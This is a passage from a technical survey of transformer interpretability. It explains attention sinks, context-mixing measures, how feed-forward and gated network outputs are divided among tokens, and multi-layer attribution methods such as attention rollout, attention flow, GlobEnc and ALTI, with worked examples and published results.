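where $\alpha$ is the sink's attention weight, $p_1$ is its projected value vector, $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other tokens' vectors, and $\gamma$ is their average dot product with $p_1$. Suppose that $p_1$ has length 0.3, the others have length 1, and the cosine is −0.2. The output then has length 0.30 when the sink gets all the attention, but only 0.27 when it gets 0.88. If the vectors were perpendicular, there would still be a minimum of 0.29 at a weight of 0.92. The minimum therefore isn't evidence that the sink opposes the other tokens, and the case for suppression rests on the measured cosines and the interventions.

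### Designs that reduce sinks

If sinks provide a way to turn heads off, a model with a more direct way to do so should need fewer sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) studies one such mechanism. The layer computes a gate from the representation at the receiving position and multiplies the head's output by it. When the gate is close to zero, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

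Sun and colleagues tested several kinds of gate. Sinks appeared in 6.4% of heads with one gate per head, and in 4.5% with a separate gate for each coordinate of a head's output. A single gate shared by all heads left sinks in 31.2% of them. Gates that didn't depend on the input had little effect, leaving sinks in 41% to 44% of heads. Sinks thus seem to act as a switch that each head can set separately for each position and text.

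Attention maps still need careful reading when a head has a gate. The attention weights still sum to 1, so a map can show a strong link from "cup" to "it" while the gate blocks the head's output. Accounting for this requires multiplying the weights by the gate. If each coordinate has its own gate, the projected value vector also depends on the receiving position and has to be recomputed for every row of the map.

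Li and colleagues instead normalised each head's output before applying the output matrix, so that the first token's output no longer stood out. This greatly reduced sinks and lowered the average validation loss from 2.781 to 2.742 over four training runs. The models had only 152 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the benefit would hold in models of normal size. Replacing the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to 1 also reduced sinks, but the model learned more slowly.

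In existing models, Shi and colleagues set to zero the coordinates of the attention input that normalisation amplifies most. This weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, it raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that sinks can be stronger than a model needs.

Massive activations also occur in newer models that combine ordinary attention with layers that carry information in a running memory. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such models with up to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. The activations peak just before each ordinary attention layer, then drop until the next one unless the two are close together. Qwen3.5 shows this pattern even though its ordinary attention layers have gates. In six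 smaller hybrid models, deleting the four largest coordinates before each ordinary attention layer reduced average benchmark accuracy by 22% to 64%.

### How to read a map with a sink

The simplest remedy is to delete the sink's column and rescale each row so that it sums to 1 again. This makes the other cells visible, but it hides how active the head was. For example, a head updating "it" might give 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.06 to "cup", 0.03 to "nurse" and 0.01 to the remaining tokens. After rescaling, "cup" has 0.60 and "nurse" 0.30. A head without a sink could have the same row, but with the same value vectors it would bring in ten times as much from "cup". It is better to leave the remaining weights as they are and adjust the colour scale, or to print the deleted share next to each row.

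The first token's column should stay in attention maps from layers before the massive activations appear, because there the token still sends information about its own word. These are the first two layers in Llama 2 7B and the first seven in Qwen3-8B. To study the opening word of a text, one can put a newline or another unimportant token in front of it, so that the sink falls there instead.

Other tokens may need the same treatment. Cunningham and Muça Cirone identify sinks by comparing each token's vector with the start token's, and count a cosine similarity above 0.95 as a match. This is safer than deleting every bright column, since a token can also attract a lot of attention because of its meaning.

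A contribution map instead takes into account the vector each token sends. In the examples that Cunningham and Muça Cirone show from Llama 3.1 8B, the bright first column disappears. Attention weights explain only 8% of the variance in the first token's contribution weights on web pages, while the length and direction of its vector together explain 73%.

The values in a single head's contribution map sum to 1 however small the head's output is, so a head that contributes almost nothing can look as active as any other. Rescaled attention maps have the same drawback. A contribution map for the whole layer avoids it by measuring every head against the layer's total output.

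Neither version shows how much the model depends on the sink. The predictions get worse when the first token's vector shrinks, even if its cell in the map is close to zero or negative. Anyone who tests a map by removing tokens should therefore leave the sinks in place or test their removal separately.

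## Adding the residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward network to the map

After the heads have added their vectors, the layer adds the position's old representation, rescales the result and passes it through the feed-forward network. Each step changes how much of the final vector comes from each token. The effects of the residual connection and normalisation can be divided exactly among the tokens. Dividing the feed-forward network's output requires choosing a rule, and that choice can determine which token ranks first.

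### How much a position keeps of itself

Write $a_{ij}$ for everything that token $j$ sends to position $i$, summed over heads. The residual connection adds the old representation $x_i$ to the position's own term and to no other:

$$z_{i\leftarrow j} = a_{ij} \;\; (j \ne i), \qquad z_{i\leftarrow i} = a_{ii} + x_i$$

These shares sum to $z_i$. BERT's LayerNorm then subtracts each share's mean, divides every share by the standard deviation of the whole $z_i$, and multiplies by the learned factors. Any learned biases don't come from any token, so they stay in a separate term. The transformed shares and the biases add up exactly to the output.

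*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* used this split to measure how much of a position's new vector comes from other tokens. Its *context-mixing ratio* compares the length of the other tokens' summed shares with the length of the position's own share:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} z_{i\leftarrow j}\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} z_{i\leftarrow j}\big\| + \|z_{i\leftarrow i}\|}$$

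The full version uses the shares after normalisation. The table shows average ratios over 992 Wikipedia passages for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base (%) | RoBERTa-base (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with half of the total assigned to the residual connection | 48.6 | 47.9 |
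| Weighted vectors and the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Weighted vectors, the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Other tokens contribute 18.8% in the full calculation, compared with nearly everything when only the attention weights are counted. A position's own share is therefore about 4.3 times as long as everything it receives from elsewhere. The third row uses a shortcut from earlier work, which assumed that attention and the residual connection always count equally. This shortcut overstates the role of other tokens by a factor of more than two.

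The heads add so little partly because their value and output matrices shrink what passes through them. The study estimates that these matrices reduce a random vector to about 0.88 times its length in BERT-base. In BERT-tiny they stretch it to 1.86 times its length, and the mixing ratio is 37%, compared with 15% in BERT-large. Heads also give much of their attention to tokens with short vectors, such as the separator. Normalisation lowers the ratio further because its learned factors shrink the output of the heads more than the vector that bypasses them.

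The ratio at individual positions ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. In BERT's middle and later layers, masked words have ratios of 19% to 30%, compared with an average of 15% to 20% over all tokens. This makes sense, because a masked position has no word of its own to preserve and has to get its content from the rest of the text. In BERT-base and BERT-large, but not in the smaller versions, frequent words take in relatively more from their context than rare ones.

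The ratio describes one layer, and the vector that a position keeps already contains information that earlier layers brought in from other positions, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the model hardly uses context. The figures come from post-norm models. In Llama or Qwen, the residual connection carries an unnormalised representation, so the ratio could be quite different. It would be close to zero for a first token with massive activations.

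A map of these shares has most of its colour on the diagonal. To see which other tokens shaped a representation, it is better to leave the diagonal out of the colour scale and print its share next to each row.

### Dividing the output of a hidden unit

*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) notes that the feed-forward network does not move information between tokens. But its activation function is nonlinear, so applying the network to each token's share separately and adding the results would give the wrong total.

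Kobayashi and colleagues' 2023 paper on feed-forward blocks solved this with integrated gradients, the input-attribution method that averages a gradient over steps from a blank input to the real one. The paper applied the method only to the activation function $g$, with zero as the blank input.

For a single hidden unit, the integral has a simple solution. Let $x_j$ be the number that token $j$'s share adds to the unit's input, and let $s$ be the total input, with any bias counted as one more term. Each $x_j$ affects the output only through the sum, so the gradient with respect to $x_j$ is $g'$ at the sum. At a fraction $t$ of the way from zero, the sum is $ts$. Token $j$'s share of the output is therefore

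$$x_j \int_0^1 g'(ts)\,dt \;=\; x_j\,\frac{g(s)-g(0)}{s} \;=\; x_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}$$

The last step uses $g(0)=0$, which is true of ReLU, GELU and Swish. The shares add up to $g(s)$ because the $x_j$ add up to $s$.

For ReLU, the factor $g(s)/s$ is 1 when the total input $s$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. For GELU it is $\Phi(s)$, so a unit with a total input of 2 passes on 98% of each token's share, and a unit with a total input of −1 passes on 16%.

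Within one unit, every token gets the same factor, so the proportions between the tokens stay the same. The mixture changes because each unit has its own factor. A token keeps its share if it mainly feeds units with factors near 1 and loses most of it if it mainly feeds units with factors near 0. The network's two matrices also stretch some directions more than others, as the matrices in the heads do.

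*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) derives the same factor differently. It replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point $(s, g(s))$, which has slope $g(s)/s$. The two rules therefore divide a unit's output identically, as the derivation above shows, although Kobayashi and colleagues describe this one as a coarse approximation and their own as exact. However, Kobayashi and colleagues keep biases in a separate term, while *DecompX* either drops them or distributes them among the tokens.

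Exactness here means only that the shares have the right total. Many other rules also have this property.

### Building the map for a whole layer

For a pre-norm model with a plain feed-forward network, one cell of the layer-wide contribution map takes six steps:

1. Compute the share $z_{i\leftarrow j}$ of the representation after attention and the first residual connection.
2. Normalise the share, using the divisor of the whole vector $z_i$.
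3. Take the dot product of the normalised share with each hidden unit's input weights, and multiply the result by that unit's factor $g(s)/s$.
4. Multiply each unit's row of $W_2$ by the resulting number and add up the rows. The sum is the token's share of the network's output.
5. Add $z_{i\leftarrow j}$ again, because the second residual connection carries it around the network.
6. Take the length of the result.

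In a post-norm model such as BERT, the normalisation follows each of the two additions instead.

Step 5 applies to every token. In the appendix of Kobayashi and colleagues' paper, the formula for the second bypass includes only the receiving token's own share. This can't be right, because the bypass carries the whole mixture, and leaving out the other tokens' shares means the total no longer equals the layer's output. The printed formulas need this correction before they are used. If the published experiments followed them exactly, their scores for the steps after the second residual connection would also be wrong.

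Kobayashi and colleagues computed the integrals numerically and warned that the method would take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. The closed form removes the integrals, but each position still needs a separate vector for every token it can attend to. In a causal model with a 1,000-token input, the network processes about 500 times as many vectors as in a normal run.

### The three tokens after the network

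In the earlier three-token example, the weighted vectors were (−0.14, 0.07) for A, (0.40, 0) for B and (0.10, 0.35) for C. Suppose they now enter a network with a single ReLU unit, which has input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (0, 1). For simplicity, this example omits normalisation and the receiving token's old representation.

The unit receives 0.21 from A, −0.40 from B and 0.25 from C, which sum to 0.06. The total is positive, so the factor is 1 and the tokens' shares of the output are (0, 0.21), (0, −0.40) and (0, 0.25). With the bypass added, they become (−0.14, 0.28), (0.40, −0.40) and (0.10, 0.60). Their lengths are 0.313, 0.566 and 0.608, so C overtakes B.

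The ranking changes even though the feed-forward network barely moves the output, from (0.36, 0.42) to (0.36, 0.48). The shares are long compared with this change only because they nearly cancel. Their lengths add up to 0.86, about 14 times the 0.06 that the unit outputs.

Such lengths can overstate a token's influence. Without C, the unit's input would be −0.19 and its output would fall from 0.06 to 0. Removing C therefore changes the network's output by 0.06, although C's share there is 0.25. The next table compares the lengths with the change in the final vector when each token is removed and the unit recomputed. It also includes a second rule for dividing the output, the *Shapley value* from game theory, which adds the tokens one at a time and averages each token's effect over every possible order.

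| Measure | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length before the network | 0.157 | **0.400** | 0.364 |
| Length after the network, with $g(s)/s$ | 0.313 | 0.566 | **0.608** |
| Length after the network, with Shapley values | 0.240 | 0.452 | **0.505** |
| Change in the final vector when removed | 0.191 | **0.566** | 0.422 |

Both rules rank C first, but removing B changes the result more than removing C does. A small change to B's vector would also change the ranking. If the vector were (0.47, 0) instead of (0.40, 0), the unit's input would be −0.01, so the unit would switch off and all three shares of its output would be zero. B would then rank first again, with 0.470 to C's 0.364.

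Shapley values have a clear advantage over $g(s)/s$ when the total input of a ReLU unit is negative. In that case, $g(s)/s$ gives every token a share of zero, even if one token kept the unit from activating. In the earlier example where "nurse" sends −4 to a unit and "cup" sends 1, the Shapley values are −0.5 for "nurse" and 0.5 for "cup". They still add up to the unit's output of zero, but they show that "nurse" suppressed the activation that "cup" would have caused.

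They are also slow to compute. Kobayashi and colleagues needed more than 15 minutes for a 15-token text, even using approximate versions on BERT-tiny, while integrated gradients took less than a second. On ten short texts, the two rules gave similar results for how much each component changes the map. This is reassuring for averages over many tokens, but it doesn't show that individual cells agree.

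### How much the map changes in BERT and GPT-2

Kobayashi and colleagues computed such maps for 11 masked models (nine versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa) and for two causal models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million. All 13 are much smaller than current models. The texts were Wikipedia passages and sentences from film reviews.

To measure how much a component changes the map, they made one map that stops just before the component and another that stops just after it. They listed the cells of each map and computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists. The change score is $1-\rho$. A score of 0 means the component leaves the ranking of the cells unchanged, and 1 means the two rankings are unrelated. The table shows averages over layers for the Wikipedia passages.

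| Component | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Normalisation | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The feed-forward network therefore changes the mixture, as the theory allows. It changes the mixture most in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base, and in the early layers of GPT-2. The other models gave similar results, with the same difference between masked and causal models.

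Normalisation changes the map even more, although it mostly rescales. Part of this comes from the learned factors, which enlarge some coordinates and shrink others. Another part may come from the score, which ranks all the cells of the map together. Normalisation divides all the shares at one position by the same number, so the token that contributes most there stays the same. But it divides each row by a different number, which can change how cells in different rows rank against each other. Some of the 0.27 and 0.38 may therefore be unrelated to which tokens matter to a given position.

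The score has two other weaknesses. Every cell counts equally, so changes among the many tiny cells can outweigh a change among the largest ones. In a causal model, about half the cells are always zero, and including them raises the correlation, which makes the scores of BERT and GPT-2 hard to compare. Computing the correlation separately for each row, using only the tokens that the position can attend to, would avoid mixing rows and counting the cells that are always zero.

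### Which pairs of tokens the network strengthens

To find out what the network emphasises, Kobayashi and colleagues subtracted the map before the network from the map after it. They averaged the differences for each pair of token types, leaving out pairs that occurred only once. One of the researchers sorted the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer into categories, such as pieces of one word, compound nouns and common expressions. The table gives some of these pairs.

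| Model and layer | Strengthened pairs |
| --- | --- |
| BERT, layer 1 | "trans" and "cend", "outer" and "space", "soap" and "opera" |
| BERT, layer 2 | "latin" and "america", "national" and "guard" |
| BERT, layer 11 | "highway" and "highway", "farmers" and "agricultural" |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | "stud" and "ies", "begin" and "ning" |
| GPT-2, layer 3 | "rather" and "than", "among" and "others" |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | "operational" and "not", "degrees" and "having" |

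In the early layers, many pairs are pieces of one word or words from one expression. For example, in "She loves math rather than engaging in", the feed-forward network in GPT-2's third layer increases the share of "rather" in the representation of "than". In BERT's eleventh layer, most of the top pairs are the same word in two places. Many pairs from GPT-2's late layers have no obvious connection.

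Pairs like "soap opera" also occur together often, but in BERT co-occurrence was only weakly related to how much the network strengthened a pair. Kobayashi and colleagues measured co-occurrence with pointwise mutual information, which is how much more often two tokens occur together than they would by chance. Its rank correlation with the strengthening was 0.06 to 0.14, depending on the layer.

This rules out co-occurrence as a general explanation, but not for the top pairs, because the correlation covers all pairs and the top 50 per layer have little influence on it. Kobayashi and colleagues counted two tokens as occurring together if they were in the same article, sentence or stretch of 512 tokens. A count of neighbouring words would have been a better test, because "soap" and "opera" stand out much more in it.

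The categories are tentative because only one person annotated the pairs, so it is unknown how consistently someone else would apply them. The top 50 pairs are also extreme cases and, like the top sentences for an attention head, don't show what the network does to the rest. The comparison with 50 random pairs and 50 random neighbouring pairs does show that the strengthened pairs differ from pairs drawn at random.

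Before subtracting, Kobayashi and colleagues scaled both maps so that the values in each column, which belong to one source token, sum to 1. A high score for "rather" and "than" therefore means that "than" received a larger share of what "rather" contributes across the text. This share can rise because "rather" contributes less to other positions.

These experiments show that the network changes the proportions of the tokens in a representation. They don't show that later layers use the changed proportions, because nobody intervened on the model. One could test this by reversing the network's effect on "rather" at the position of "than" and checking whether the next prediction changes.

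### Why much of the change disappears again

The residual connection and normalisation undo most of the feed-forward network's changes to the map. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the map before the network with the map after each later step. The difference was large after the network itself, but small once they had included the next normalisation.

The residual connection dilutes the feed-forward network's change to the map because the vector that bypasses the network is long. In most layers of BERT and GPT-2, this vector is more than twice as long as the network's output. The exceptions are layers 10 and 11 in BERT and the early layers in GPT-2, which are among the layers where the network changes the map most.

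The normalisation after the network also reduces the change, because its learned factors tend to be small in the few coordinates where the network's output has extreme values. In the layers where the network has a large effect, the correlation between the factor and the average size of the output ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT-base and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. In RoBERTa it was weak, between −0.28 and 0.01, although the rank correlations in the large version were around −0.5.

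Kobayashi and colleagues then left out the 1% of coordinates with the smallest factors, about eight of the 768 in each model. Without them, the network's average change score was only 0.09 in BERT, down from 0.21, and 0.02 in GPT-2, down from 0.15. So more than half of the network's measured effect in BERT, and nearly all of it in GPT-2, depends on these few coordinates.

They suggest that the extreme values mark possible changes to the mixture, that normalisation then removes most of these changes, and that part of the layer's work is therefore redundant. A simpler explanation is that length is a poor measure before normalisation, because a vector's length depends mostly on its largest coordinates, whether or not the next component uses them much.

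Suppose that one token's share is (0.1, 5) and another's is (1, 1), and that the next normalisation has learned factors of 1 and 0.1. The lengths are 5.00 and 1.41 before these factors are applied, and 0.51 and 1.00 afterwards, so the second token now has the larger one. The order reverses without any cancellation, because the first map gave a lot of weight to a coordinate that barely affects the next component. If this explanation is right, the map after normalisation is the one to use, and the large changes before it are partly an artefact.

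Removing the extreme values would help distinguish the two explanations. If the values carry useful signals, removing them should affect the model's predictions even after normalisation has shrunk them, but if they matter only to the measurement, it should have little effect. The answer isn't obvious, because extreme coordinates are sometimes essential, as in the hybrid models that lost accuracy without their massive activations.

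The effect also depends on where the normalisation is placed. In BERT, it rescales the main path, so the shrunken values stay small for every later layer. In GPT-2, it rescales only the copy that the next component receives. The main path keeps the extreme values, and a later layer with different learned factors could still use them. In a pre-norm model such as GPT-2, "cancellation" therefore means only that these values have little effect on the next component.

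### Whether the larger map predicts better

If the feed-forward network changes which tokens matter, a map that includes it should better identify the words behind a prediction. Modarressi and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, fine-tuned on four classification tasks. They started from GlobEnc, an earlier method that includes every part of the layer except the feed-forward network and combines the maps of all layers into one, and added the network using the factor $g(s)/s$.

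The test masks the words that the map ranks highest and measures how far the probability of the original prediction falls, averaged over different numbers of masked words. This resembles comprehensiveness, and a larger fall is better. Masking words instead of deleting them keeps the texts closer to BERT's training data.

| Task | Without the network | With the network | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
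| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.307 | 0.326 | 0.340 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.579 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 0.342 | 0.354 | 0.381 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.401 | 0.406 | 0.445 |

The last column shows results for integrated gradients applied to the whole model, from the input words to the prediction. Adding the feed-forward network improves the map's results on all four tasks, but only by 1% to 7%, and the map still does worse than integrated gradients. This fits the finding that the later steps undo much of what the network does to the map.

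These results are the best evidence that including the network makes a map more faithful, because they measure predictions. But they don't test the map of a single layer, since GlobEnc combines all the layers before ranking the words. Its way of combining them may lose some of the information the network adds.

### Gated networks

Most current models use gated networks. *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) calls SwiGLU the common choice in modern transformers. Each hidden unit then multiplies two sums over tokens. With $a = \sum_j a_j$ for the gate and $b = \sum_k b_k$ for the other factor, the unit's value is

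$$\text{Swish}(a)\,b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} \sum_j \sum_k a_j\, b_k$$

The formula gives no reason to assign a term with $j \ne k$ to one token of the pair rather than the other.

Suppose that "nurse" contributes 2 to the gate and nothing to the other factor, while "cup" contributes 3 to the other factor and nothing to the gate. The unit's value is 5.28. Either token alone would have produced zero. Four reasonable rules divide the value as follows:

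| Rule | "nurse" | "cup" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the other factor as fixed and divide the gate | 5.28 | 0 |
| Treat the gate as fixed and divide the other factor | 0 | 5.28 |
| Shapley values | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Integrated gradients through both factors | 2.94 | 2.34 |

All four have the right total. The last one reflects both factors because the derivative of a gated network has a separate term for each, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) shows. It gives "nurse" slightly more only because Swish is curved.

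Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU among the functions their method covers. They are right in that integrated gradients can divide its output completely. But the simple factor $g(s)/s$ no longer applies, because SwiGLU has no single sum $s$. They also didn't test a gated model.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting the output by hidden unit instead of by token. The units' outputs add up, so this split is exact for gated networks too. But it doesn't show which tokens contributed.

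The closest later method for tokens is DePass. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, applied it to Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters and to two Qwen2 models. It holds the attention weights and the hidden units' values fixed, and then divides each unit's output with a softmax over the tokens' inputs to the unit:

$$\text{share of token } j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}\; g(s)$$

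These shares all have the same sign, so none can be large merely because another offsets it. In the three-token example, A, B and C get 39%, 21% and 40% of the unit's 0.06. With the bypass added, B stays first with a length of 0.400, and C follows with 0.387. This agrees with the ranking by removal.

However, the rule gives B credit for an output that B reduced. It also gives a share to tokens that send nothing to a unit, because $e^0$ is 1. If one token supplies an input of 3 and 99 others supply zero, the first gets only 17% of the output and the others get 83%. The formula also assumes a single input sum per unit. Units in the Llama and Qwen2 models are gated and have two, and the formula doesn't specify how to treat the pair.

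On Llama 2 13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by several attention and gradient methods. But this tests the whole method, including how it follows tokens through the layers, so it doesn't show that the softmax is a good way to divide the feed-forward network's output.

No published map of this kind seems to exist for mixture-of-experts models as of October 2026. Kobayashi and colleagues left Mixtral, an early open model of this type, for future work. One could hold the choice of networks fixed, divide each chosen network's output among the tokens using one of the rules above, and scale the shares by the weight the model gives that network. But the map would omit any influence a token had on the choice itself, such as the effect of "nurse" on which eight of Qwen3's 128 networks processed the position.

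## Following contributions through all the layers

The vector at the position of "cup" in a late layer holds information from many tokens, so an attention map of that layer alone doesn't show how much the word "cup" contributed. Measuring that requires tracing contributions back through every layer below.

### How much of a word remains at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how well a position in BERT still represents its own word in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They used 408 texts with an average of 58 tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear function to turn a representation back into the token's input vector, and then picked the most similar token in the same text. This method found the right token 93% of the time even in the last layer.

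They also used gradients to measure how sensitive each representation is to each input token. The input token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of this sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

These results are compatible, because picking one token out of 58 requires only a recognisable trace of it. The 30.6% is harder to reconcile with the context-mixing ratio, which implies that a position in BERT keeps about 81% of its own vector in an average layer. But the two are calculated differently. Brunner and colleagues measure the length of each token's contribution separately and then add the lengths, while the ratio adds the other tokens' contributions first, so that opposing ones cancel, and then measures the length of the sum. A claim that "a third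 of this vector comes from 'cup'" therefore means little if the reader doesn't know which measure was used.

### Different weights with the same output

In a long enough text, different attention weights can give a head the same output. Suppose a head's value vectors have one coordinate, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Brunner and colleagues proved that with $n$ tokens and $d_h$ coordinates per head, the weights can change in at least $n - d_h - 1$ independent directions without changing their sum or the head's output. BERT's heads have 64 coordinates, so at least one such direction exists for any text of more than 65 tokens.

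They propose *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this removes the high attention to the separator in the middle layers. A token with a projected value vector of zero always gets zero effective attention, so this removal is consistent with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for the separator.

The proof doesn't show that the model could have computed other weights for the same text. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the same objection to hand-made alternatives. But the proof applies to contributions as well as weights. In the example, the middle token contributes 1.2 to the output with the first set of weights and 0.4 with the second.

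### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat an attention weight as the proportion of a position's information that comes from another position. A path from an input word to a late position then carries the product of the weights along it, and the word's total is the sum over all paths. *Attention rollout* calculates this sum in three steps:

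1. Average the attention maps of all heads in each layer.
2. Average each result half and half with the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, from the last layer down to the first.

Take two layers that both have the attention rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Averaging with the identity gives (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.1, 0.15, 0.75). The last token's row in the product is

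$$\begin{aligned}
\text{first token:}\quad & 0.1\cdot 1 + 0.15\cdot 0.25 + 0.75\cdot 0.1 = 0.2125\\
\text{second token:}\quad & 0.15\cdot 0.75 + 0.75\cdot 0.15 = 0.225\\
\text{third token:}\quad & 0.75\cdot 0.75 = 0.5625
\end{aligned}$$

*Attention flow* uses the same matrices but treats the weights as capacities. For each input word, it finds the largest amount that could pass from the word to the late position without exceeding any capacity. A single path can carry no more than its smallest weight. In the example, this gives 0.35, 0.30 and 0.75. The values don't sum to 1 because the method finds each word's maximum separately.

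Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer bidirectional model to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They then blanked out each word in turn and compared the effects with the attention scores. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw weights from the first layer reached 0.69, probably because positions there still represent individual words. Rollout and flow helped much less on a small version of BERT that classified film reviews, where correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

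Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. With $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say that the computation is proportional to $d^2n^4$ for flow and $dn^2$ for rollout. At 36 layers and 1,000 tokens, the first expression is 36 million times the second. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

### Why rollout drifts to the first token

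In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of every attention map is (1, 0, 0, …). When rollout traces a contribution back layer by layer, any share that reaches the first position stays there, while some of the share at every other position moves to earlier ones. Adding layers with the same map to the example therefore increases the first position's share.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
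| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.225 | 0.563 |
| 12 | 0.892 | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| 36 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | 0.00003 |

The text affects only how fast rollout concentrates on the first token. If every later position puts just 0.1 of its attention on the first token in each layer, rollout over 36 layers assigns that token at least 84%. Abnar and Zuidema tested only bidirectional models and warned that both rollout and attention flow would favour early tokens in causal ones. They suggested normalising for the range of tokens each position can attend to, but didn't test this.

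The problem is easy to see in recent models. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, computed rollout for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B and found nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as Llama's start token, regardless of the text. They attribute this to attention sinks. Sinks speed up the drift, but the table shows that it would happen without them.

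To fix this, Liang and colleagues separate the paths by how many times they pass through attention instead of the residual connection. Rollout gives both routes equal weight in every layer, so in a 36-layer model, the average path passes through attention 18 times. Only 36 of the 69 billion possible paths pass through it exactly once. If attention adds as little per layer as it does in BERT, rollout greatly overstates the contribution of paths that pass through attention many times.

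Maps of short paths differ clearly between texts. Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise which text a map came from, using maps from other models, then tested it on maps from Qwen2-1.5B. The classifier correctly identified the text for 28% of rollout maps, 53% of maps of paths with one attention step and 77% of maps of paths with three. The short-path maps therefore keep information that rollout loses, although this test doesn't show that the maps are faithful.

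### Better maps for each layer: GlobEnc and ALTI

Rollout can multiply any maps whose rows sum to 1, so it can be improved by replacing the attention weights with contributions. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) does this for BERT, using the lengths of the tokens' shares after both residual connections and both normalisations in each layer, but it leaves out the feed-forward network.

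They judged the result by its rank correlation with a gradient method. On film reviews, the correlation was −0.24 for standard rollout, 0.44 for lengths without the residual connection, 0.73 for lengths with it, and 0.77 for the full method. Including only the first of the two normalisations reduced it to −0.21. Lengths depend heavily on a few extreme coordinates, which may be why leaving out the second normalisation lowers the correlation so much.

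*ALTI*, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaces the length with a distance. Let $t_{ij}$ be token $j$'s share of the attention block's output $y_i$, and let $\|\cdot\|_1$ be the sum of a vector's absolute coordinates. The contribution is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - t_{ij}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - t_{ik}\|_1\big)}$$

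ALTI gives contributions of 0, 0.42 and 0.58 for the three tokens A, B and C of the earlier example, where the output is (0.36, 0.42). These values are close to the contribution weights of −0.07, 0.47 and 0.60, except that ALTI sets negative contributions to zero. Using absolute values instead of squares keeps extreme coordinates from dominating.

The table shows how well the methods did when the researchers deleted words from BERT's input. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better.

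| Method | Short film reviews: comp. | suff. | Long film reviews: comp. | suff. | Verb agreement: comp. | suff. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

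GlobEnc does worse than integrated gradients on all three datasets even though it correlates highly with a gradient method, so agreement between two explanations doesn't replace testing each one. ALTI seems to work because it uses distances. Switching from lengths to distances, with everything else the same, raised comprehensiveness on short reviews from 0.134 to 0.300.

Both methods estimate how much of each word is in the final representation. They don't take the classifier into account, so a word gets the same score whether it counts for or against the predicted class.

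### Contributions to a predicted word

For language models, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, start from the logit, the score of a possible next word. In a pre-norm model, the final representation is a sum, so the logit is also a sum. It has one term for the input vector at the last position, one for each feed-forward network, and one for each position that each attention layer reads from.

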